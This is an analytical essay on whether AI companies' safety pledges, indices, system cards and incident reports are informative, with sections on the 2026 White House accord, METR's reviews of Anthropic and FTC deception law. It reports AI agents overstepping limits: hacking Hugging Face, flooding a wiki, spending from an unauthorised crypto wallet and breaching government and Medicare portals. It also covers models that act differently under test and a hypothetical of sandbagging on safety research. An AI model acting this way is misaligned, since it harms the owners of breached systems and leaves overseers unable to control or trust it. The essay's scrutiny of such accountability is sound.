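In 2018 the researcher Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* that companies and governments liked ethics because it was an easier option than law. He listed conditions that ethics programmes should meet, including independent external oversight and a clear statement of how the company's commitments relate to existing law.

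In 2019, Thomas Metzinger accused the EU's expert group, of which he was a member, of ethics washing. He had worked on a list of red lines for AI, including autonomous weapons, but the published guidelines mentioned only "critical concerns". He concluded that industry encourages ethical debate to delay regulation, though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

That spring, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) with eight outside members, then closed it little more than a week later, before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Critics could call the council ethics washing and then cite its closure as proof that Google had never been serious. But the episode also showed that employees can hold a company to its stated values.

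Elettra Bietti replied to the critics in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agreed that companies misuse ethics, but thought some critics had started to treat moral philosophy itself as a corporate trick. People need moral reasoning to explain what is wrong with a company's conduct, including its ethics washing. Ben Green took a similar middle position in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021). He thought the principles companies publish are often vague and lack enforcement, and that they focus on individual engineers and ignore the business model, but he wanted to reform tech ethics rather than abandon it.

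### The argument and its weak point

The critics' argument has roughly four steps:

1. Making a pledge costs a company little.
2. Outsiders usually can't see whether the company keeps the pledge, so breaking it costs little too.
3. Careless companies therefore have as much reason to pledge as careful ones, and a pledge says little about which kind of company made it.
4. The public and legislators may still find pledges reassuring, and put off regulation.

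The third step holds for the same reason that buyers learn nothing from a certification mark if good and bad products are equally likely to carry it. The fourth step also requires that people read too much into the pledge, because an uninformative pledge can't delay a law otherwise.

Some critics would accept nothing as evidence against a charge of ethics washing. If a vendor appoints an ethics board, they call it a cover. If the board criticises the vendor's product, they say the vendor allows mild criticism to look honest, and if the vendor withdraws the product, they say it is buying goodwill. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026 over safety concerns. A delay can cost a company sales, so the halt looks like more than display. But critics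 determined to see it as a publicity exercise could cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the next day that the company needed to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety".

A critic can avoid this problem by saying in advance what would prove her wrong. It helps to divide the charge into separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
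|---|---|---|
| The company breaks its pledge | An audit or a leak shows that a promised practice doesn't exist | Outsiders confirm that it does |
| The pledge changed nothing | The company already did everything it promised | The company started something new and costly |
| The pledge misleads people | Readers think the company promised more than it did | Readers describe the pledge correctly |
| The pledge delays regulation | Companies cite it when they oppose a law | Companies support a law that would make it binding |

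Suppose a hiring vendor pledges that a person will read every application its tool rejects. If recruiters opened 20% of rejected applications before the pledge and 21% afterwards, the pledge was mostly for show. If they opened 95% afterwards, it was real, even if the vendor also enjoyed the publicity. This comparison doesn't require establishing the vendor's motives, but it does require access to the vendor's records from both periods.

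### Scoring the 2023 pledges

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, starting in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.

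Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed 76% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had guessed at random. The whole team then settled the disagreements, many of which arose because the commitments were vague, such as one simply to protect children.

The companies met 53% of the 30 criteria on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst at showing how they protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this.

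A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't show that the company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret.

High scores can be misleading too. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks for watermarking. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company that published a lot but changed little could therefore score well, and critics call that behaviour ethics washing.

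The scores also lack a baseline. Every company reported what its models can do, but companies have to do that anyway to sell them. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's existing practices better.

A comparison of companies' claims about their pledges with the evidence came closer to testing the charge. Salesforce, for example, cited its payments to people who find flaws as evidence that it encourages outsiders to report them. But it didn't say that the payment scheme covered its AI systems, so it got no point. Salesforce could answer this criticism by publishing the scheme's terms, which makes it much fairer than a general complaint about insincerity.

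### Grading the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and relies more on expert judgment. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. They used companies' publications, including system cards, as well as news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew about, and could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

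Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

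Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all pledged to pause on their own if their AI approached certain danger thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped these pledges. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers said these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Readers can check this without trusting the reviewers' grades by comparing the old and new versions of a company's policy. The comparison shows that the pledges were less firm than people may have thought, but it doesn't show that the companies never meant to keep them.

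The grades depend on the institute's views. It campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results by saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself, which let customers download a model and add their own safeguards.

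These are only two of the 37 indicators, and a campaigning organisation can still gather accurate evidence. A more serious limitation is that the institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones.

### What companies' words can show

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 safety-related documents from three companies that make chatbots. It found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who is accountable. The companies also presented their internal committees as a form of governance and called for regulation selectively. In the researchers' view, such language makes companies look like responsible stewards of AI while limiting outside oversight.

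The charge may be right, but the documents alone can't show it. A careful company would also describe its internal committees and say that users share some responsibility. To learn whether this language is a sign of carelessness, researchers would need to compare companies whose conduct they already knew and see whether the careless ones wrote differently.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in OpenAI's publications from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of 424 web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. Use of these words peaked in 2024 at seven occurrences, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times that year. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven used an ethics word in the text. The article that used ethics words most often announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job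 title at Uber included one.

The tags are a small but clear case of labels that overstate what the articles contain. The low count of ethics words is harder to interpret. An article about privacy or child protection deals with ethics even if it never uses the word, and a company that wanted to display its ethics would presumably mention them more often. Wilfley and colleagues say OpenAI uses the word rhetorically, and they see its rarity as a sign that the company's public discussion has narrowed. If frequent use would have been called ethics washing and rare use is called neglect, we can't use the word count to tell a good company from a bad one.

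Wording is generally weak evidence because companies can change it so easily. Internal records are better evidence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before an incident in which its AI hacked the company Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails, and a study of OpenAI's website could not have uncovered the ignored concerns.

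### In defence of pledges

Pledges give outsiders something to hold a company to. Four labs had put their promises to pause in writing, and without that record the reviewers could not have said that the labs had weakened them. A lab that had never promised anything might have avoided the criticism. Similarly, a watchdog group could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own published rules when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. If critics treat every pledge as ethics washing, the safest course for a company is to make none.

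The weakened pledges also count against the idea that pledges are empty, since a company has little reason to rewrite a promise that doesn't constrain it. A critic could answer that the promises never constrained the labs if the labs dropped them as soon as they might have had to act on them. The timing of the change would help settle this. A lab that revises a pledge while the danger threshold is still far off may be having second thoughts about the policy, but a revision the week before a model reaches the threshold suggests that the lab would not have kept its promise.

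A lab can have honest reasons for revising a pledge. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so some early promises were bound to be badly designed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that how to address the risks "is still under discussion". A lab might also decide that pausing while others continue would only give a less careful rival the lead.

Uncertainty about method is a better reason to change how a lab tests its models than to remove a limit on what it will do with them. If labs were only learning from experience, some of their revisions should make their rules stricter, and some have done so. Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to the risks its framework covers, and Meta now describes its risks in more detail. But the changes to the pause pledges all suited the labs. That fits competitive pressure better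 than learning, though a lab that responds to pressure isn't necessarily insincere.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball, nobody announced any way to enforce it.

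All six companies signed the same document, but they had very different records.

| Company | Share of 2023 criteria met | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Did not sign | F (xAI) |

If these ratings are even roughly right, a signature is a poor indicator of how careful a company is. The ratings rely heavily on what the companies publish, so their broad agreement about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta is not strong confirmation.

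*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out deadlines that the White House published in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

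These steps are more precise than "protect children", and outsiders could check some of them, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. But the list sets no deadline for finishing the audits or publishing the findings, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had found anything. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though she runs a firm that sells AI assessments.

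Secrecy would make the accord hard to judge even if the companies kept to it. The White House has already shown some willingness to keep safety arrangements private. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release, and that only participating companies would see it.

The deadlines could still show whether the accord changes anything. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, so compliance alone will prove little. By July, for instance, Anthropic had already committed to third-party audits. At that time, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and they urged Meta to set up ways to audit its safety framework. If xAI has a working team in 2027 and an auditor examines Meta's framework,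 the accord will probably have achieved something. If only the companies that already had such arrangements can show them, the charge of ethics washing will look stronger.

It is too early to say whether the accord will delay regulation. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks. Trump already opposed new federal legislation, so if no law passed in the following months, that would not show that the accord had prevented one. The accord also did not stop regulators from using existing law. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the day after the signing that the Federal Trade Commission would investigate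 AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence of delay would be a signatory telling Congress that the accord makes a proposed law unnecessary.

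## What can an outsider learn from an AI lab's own safety reports?

Much of what the public knows about an AI model's safety comes from the company that sells it, partly through the system cards that labs publish with their major models. The lab decides what to test, does most of the testing and writes up the results. But readers can learn more from a system card than from a badge or a pledge, because it contains specific claims that may turn out to be wrong.

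### Inside a system card

For the most serious dangers, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) compares the model with thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards a model needs. For other dangers, it mostly compares the model with other models.

| Area | What Anthropic reports | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Treated as able to help make known weapons (CB-1) but not new ones (CB-2) | Two thresholds in its policy |
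| AI research | No sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI | A threshold of twofold acceleration |
| Misalignment | "Low" risk of catastrophic harm | An argument in a separate report |
| Cyberattacks | No sign that it can develop new kinds of attack | Earlier models, which it equalled or beat on every test reported |
| Work as an agent | Refused malicious requests least often | Other models Anthropic tested |

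The last result is unflattering, but Anthropic tested how the model carries out tasks on a computer without the extra safeguards that it applies in the released product. Readers can learn something about the model from the result, but not how often a customer's malicious request would succeed.

Anthropic's case on new weapons rests partly on its finding that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Comparing each model with the last can hide gradual change. If every model were 10% more capable than the one before, each would look much like its predecessor, but the tenth successor would be about 2.6 times as capable as the original. The list of weaknesses offers some protection against this, because Anthropic could not make the same argument for a model that had overcome them.

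The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November, gives more detail about the biology tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Teams used the model on research tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

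Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees that the model had not reached CB-2, but he wants to know what number would have shown that it had. A single cut-off might be too crude, since a model could save specialists weeks of reading without bringing anyone closer to a weapon. Anthropic could still say in advance which combination of results would change its mind. Otherwise readers can't tell whether it applied a threshold or decided after seeing the results.

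### From test results to "low" risk

Misalignment is when a model acts in ways its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted. On this subject, the Opus 5.5 card relies on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which argues for its conclusion through eight numbered claims. These include the claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. This format helps because a critic can say exactly which claim she rejects.

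One of the eight claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, each concluding only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose four checks would each miss a dangerous model half the time. If their failures were unrelated, the model would pass all four only about 6% of the time, but if a single blind spot caused all the failures, it would pass all four half the time. One possible shared blind spot is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. According to the newsletter Transformer, this problem led the outside evaluator Apollo Research to doubt its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

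The most detailed published criticism of how Anthropic draws conclusions from evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Risk Report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

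METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field since its release. Someone who believed the conclusion because of Anthropic's survey was therefore right, but for a poor reason, since the same survey might have reassured her about a more dangerous model.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument still depended substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

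### Checking one claim

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says its measures do not show that AI has doubled the speed of its development work for a sustained period. This threshold matters because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. A reader would need the items in the table to check the claim. Much of what is now public appeared only in November, when METR published its own assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

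| What a reader would need | What is public |
|---|---|
| The threshold | Twofold, sustained and caused by AI |
| How fast models are improving | METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How much the method matters | Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 for different choices, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included |
| How much of the increase AI caused | METR's guess of about 80% |
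| The evidence behind these judgments | Less than half of what METR found most informative |

These figures don't settle the matter. If development runs at twice its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, just under the threshold. But METR would not be surprised if the true pace were only 1.3 times the earlier one, or if it were nearer three times. At three times, the same calculation gives 2.6, which is above the threshold.

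Anthropic's statement "Our measures do not show a doubling" is true if development has clearly not doubled, but also if the measures are too rough to detect a doubling. Readers can't tell from this wording which is the case. A hiring vendor could similarly write that its tests "do not show bias" after testing 12 applicants.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The public version left out the central estimate, which was just below two in a private version that METR read. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative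 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Mowshowitz goes further and says Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed for Mythos 5.2.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a lie. However, a reader would take "not yet" to mean that the company knew it was below the line, when it privately thought it might be above. Admitting this would probably have reduced trust in Anthropic only a little, judging by the earlier experiments in which people saw official figures with a range.

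### Who gets to test, and what they may publish

Outside testers can fill some of these gaps, but only if the lab gives them access. Bot Mutiny reports that for the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

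METR had far more access than ORCAA, which assessed HireVue's hiring software from documents and interviews. But as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Publication was the weakest part of the arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. In return, METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It was also free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

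Readers of the assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence. They have some reason to, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice, and its agreement is more informative than that of a tester that never objects. But METR depends on labs for access, and any tester that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. Some of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and another team might have interpreted it differently.

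In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says only that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". To judge how much the testing supports the determination, a reader would have to find out who did it, how long they had, and what result would have counted as inconsistent. If the testers had two days and a public version of the model, they might have been unable to find any evidence against the determination.

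### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about the general-purpose models that other AI products depend on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own models. The Index's researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

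*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from AICatNews, reports that AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency. IBM came first, and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney came last.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Updated 100 | 40 |

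The drop from 58 to 40 may be partly because labs are concealing more, but the index also became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones stricter, so that a company had to disclose something useful to get the point. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) treats the drop as proof of more concealment, but a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points.

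Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index, but they can't explain the whole fall. If the other nine had still averaged 58, the four would have had to score about zero to bring the average down this far. The remaining explanations are the stricter indicators and greater secrecy, and the averages alone don't show how much each contributed. The researchers could find out by scoring the latest disclosures against the old indicators.

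The earlier rise is easier to interpret because the indicators stayed the same, but the way information was collected changed. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) explains that for the second edition, companies submitted reports that could include previously unpublished information. Some of the 21-point improvement may have come from companies disclosing more when asked, which would be a good reason to keep asking them.

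A high score doesn't mean a model is safe. One of the original indicators was whether a company disclosed the wages it paid people who prepare data, which matters to those workers but doesn't show whether the model helps with weapons. A long safety report can also leave out much of what the index covers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on an earlier pair of Anthropic models, describes a lengthy system card but lists the models' size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

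Neither document contains much about how a model affects people after its release. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* looked at how 13 organisations publicly document these effects and found uneven progress. It warns that companies increasingly share information in private, which isn't enough for the public to hold them to account.

### Admitting failures

Like other two-sided messages, a safety report that describes failures may seem more honest than one that doesn't. The failures OpenAI disclosed in 2026 were often serious, but outsiders had exposed some of its agents' behaviour before it began reporting such cases regularly.

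In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define when and how it would share such incidents.

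OpenAI soon published incident reports under the new framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first six in mid-September. By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and spent money from it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, which OpenAI classed as critical, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not name the website.

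Australia's experience shows why the timing of a disclosure matters. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament:

- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of past agent runs.
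- On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible, using an address meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff noticed the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials knew about it.

The first delay reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring but not on its candour, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The second delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI's email described what the agent had done and offered evidence, but a company that has broken into a government system could be expected to telephone as well. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government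 now plans to make companies report such incidents quickly.

Some failures would be almost impossible for outsiders to find. Suppose a lab discovered that its model quietly did worse work whenever researchers described a task as safety research. The lab could publish the model's scores on the same tasks with and without that description, and admit that its own monitoring had missed the difference.

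That would be fairly good evidence of candour, because the finding would embarrass the lab and readers would have the comparison they need to interpret it. The lab could instead have published only the first score with an assurance that it was working on the problem, or published nothing.

The number of incidents a lab publishes doesn't show how open it is, because that number depends on how many incidents happen, how many the lab detects and how many of those it chooses to reveal. A lab that lists 19 incidents could have had 20 and hidden one, or it could have had 200. A lab that lists none may be unusually safe, or it may not be looking for incidents. Ranking labs by how many failures they publish would penalize those that search hardest.

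Outsiders could estimate how many incidents a lab's list leaves out by compiling their own. Suppose they found 10 incidents without using the lab's list, and six of them were on it. The lab's list would then cover about 60% of incidents, so 19 published cases would suggest about 32 in total. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate assumes that incidents are equally likely to be on the lab's list whether or not outsiders can find them. In practice, outsiders mostly see incidents that leave public traces, such as posts on a wiki, and a lab has more reason to disclose those.

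### Reasons for keeping quiet

Labs can give good reasons for withholding information. If a report explained how an agent broke into a portal before anyone had fixed the weakness, other attackers could use it. This justifies waiting until the weakness is fixed to tell the public. It isn't a reason to delay telling the portal's owner, who can't fix the weakness without knowing about it.

Labs have a strong reason to keep the details of weapons tests secret, because a list of the steps a model handled well could help someone make a weapon. Publishing the questions could also spoil the test if later models trained on them. But a lab can withhold the questions and still publish how many people took part, how graders scored them and roughly what score would have crossed the threshold. It could also answer all of Mowshowitz's questions about the biology results without explaining how to make a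 weapon.

Competition is the hardest reason for redactions to assess. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information protects Anthropic's business, but there is also a safety argument for it, because a lab that reveals how it speeds up research may help less careful rivals do the same. Readers can't judge how many of the redactions this explains without seeing what Anthropic removed.

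Keeping information from rivals seems a poor explanation for the sentence in the August report. Admitting that the true figure might exceed two would have told rivals almost nothing about how to achieve it. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public details from METR's review, yet the 1.97 figure still appeared. The information may have become less sensitive by November, but it is hard to see how a rival could have used it in August.

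It may help to ask whether a company's reason for secrecy would also apply to good news. Suppose a hiring vendor says its error rates are commercially sensitive but publishes the rate for the one group on which its tool does well. Rivals learn as much from that figure as they would from the others, so commercial sensitivity can't be the whole explanation.

### Which parts inform and which only impress

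Readers learn only from the parts of a safety report that would have to change if the model were more dangerous. For example, Anthropic could not have reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often if the model had refused them most often. A statement that a lab takes safety seriously and tests its models extensively could appear in a report on any model.

Length and technical detail belong with the second kind, even though informative reports are often long. A reader may take a system card's length as a sign of quality, as the students did with nine weak arguments, and stop checking. A list of a model's achievements can also create an impression of competence that has nothing to do with safety. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch page for its November models, mentions two solved problems in black hole physics. If anything, such ability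 makes careful testing more important.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The 48% is informative because the company had reason to prefer a lower figure. To interpret the 0%, readers need to know how many trials OpenAI ran and whether it tested both models under the same conditions. A model that never misbehaves in 30 trials could still have a true rate of nearly 10%, while 3,000 clean trials would put the upper limit at about 0.1%. Because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, a model could pass it and still fail in some new way.

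Corrections are useful as well. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June and added a list of changes two days later. Most were small, such as the wrong model name on some figures, but one concerned its description of a safeguard. Readers who had relied on the first version could see what had changed, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had quietly replaced the file.

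Similarly, a hiring vendor could write, "Our tool gave the same score to 94% of 2,000 paired CVs, down from 97% for the last version." An employer who read this would know that the new version was worse in one respect, and could ask why the vendor had released it.

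## When does the law treat a trust claim as deceptive?

A vendor that advertises "Our tool gave the same score to 94% of 2,000 paired CVs" is plainly deceiving people if it never ran the test. Claims that are vague, incomplete or true only in a narrow sense are harder to judge. In the United States, judging them is mostly the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the case against TRUSTe. It applies a law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

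The FTC (1983) explained its test for deception in a policy statement that it still uses. A company deceives people if it meets three conditions:

- It says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead people.
- Those people are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company misled anyone or meant to, so its test is stricter than most philosophical accounts of manipulation. In the earlier example, the vendor chose a true badge, "Independently tested for fairness", because employers read too much into it. When reasonable people take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it, so the vendor's own market research would help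 prove the case, but even a vendor that never asked how employers read its badge could be liable.

A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority. But a company doesn't have to answer for every odd interpretation, such as the FTC's example of someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If the company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would take it. An employer may know more than the general public about hiring, but probably not about testing software.

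Small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Litton, a maker of microwave ovens, advertised a survey of service technicians and disclosed in small print that it covered only Litton-authorised agencies. The FTC decided that this disclosure was inadequate.

### Evidence, opinions and puffery

A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC argues that an advertisement implies that the advertiser has grounds for what it says. If a vendor calls its hiring tool unbiased without testing it, buyers are misled into thinking the vendor has evidence, even if the tool turns out to be unbiased.

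Puffery is exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. "The future of hiring" would probably count as puffery. But the FTC rejected a puffery defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the seller's other exaggerated claims made buyers more likely to believe that one.

Rewording a claim as an opinion gives a company only limited protection. The FTC can act if the company doesn't honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents the basis for it. The FTC also generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, since people rely on experts. An AI lab that writes "We believe our model is safe" may therefore need almost as much evidence as one that writes "Our model is safe."

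### Three familiar claims

"Our model is safe" resembles "the Safe Tire", a slogan that got the tyre maker Firestone into legal trouble in the 1970s. In a survey, about 15% of people took Firestone's advertisement to mean that every tyre was absolutely safe, which no manufacturer could guarantee. An appeals court thought that was enough to support a finding of deception. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material and has demanded "scrupulous accuracy" in them. No lab can show that a model is safe in every use, so the unqualified claim is risky. "Safety is our top priority" is much less risky because hardly any evidence could disprove it.

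"Independently audited" is a factual claim, so the company needs an audit to support it. The FTC could also ask what readers would assume about the auditor's independence and the scope of the audit. If they would think the auditor had tested the software when she had only read the vendor's documents, the claim could be deceptive. A fee that depended on a favourable result might also make it deceptive, but a normal fee probably wouldn't, since most business customers know that companies pay their auditors.

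"We test before release" is true of almost any company. To find the claim deceptive, the FTC would have to show that it implies more, such as that the company tests for the main dangers or would hold back a model that failed. If a lab released a model that had failed a serious test and advertised only that it had tested the model, it would be telling a half-truth. It would be harder to prove deception by a lab whose tests were just easy, and the FTC might need a survey showing what people take the claim to mean.

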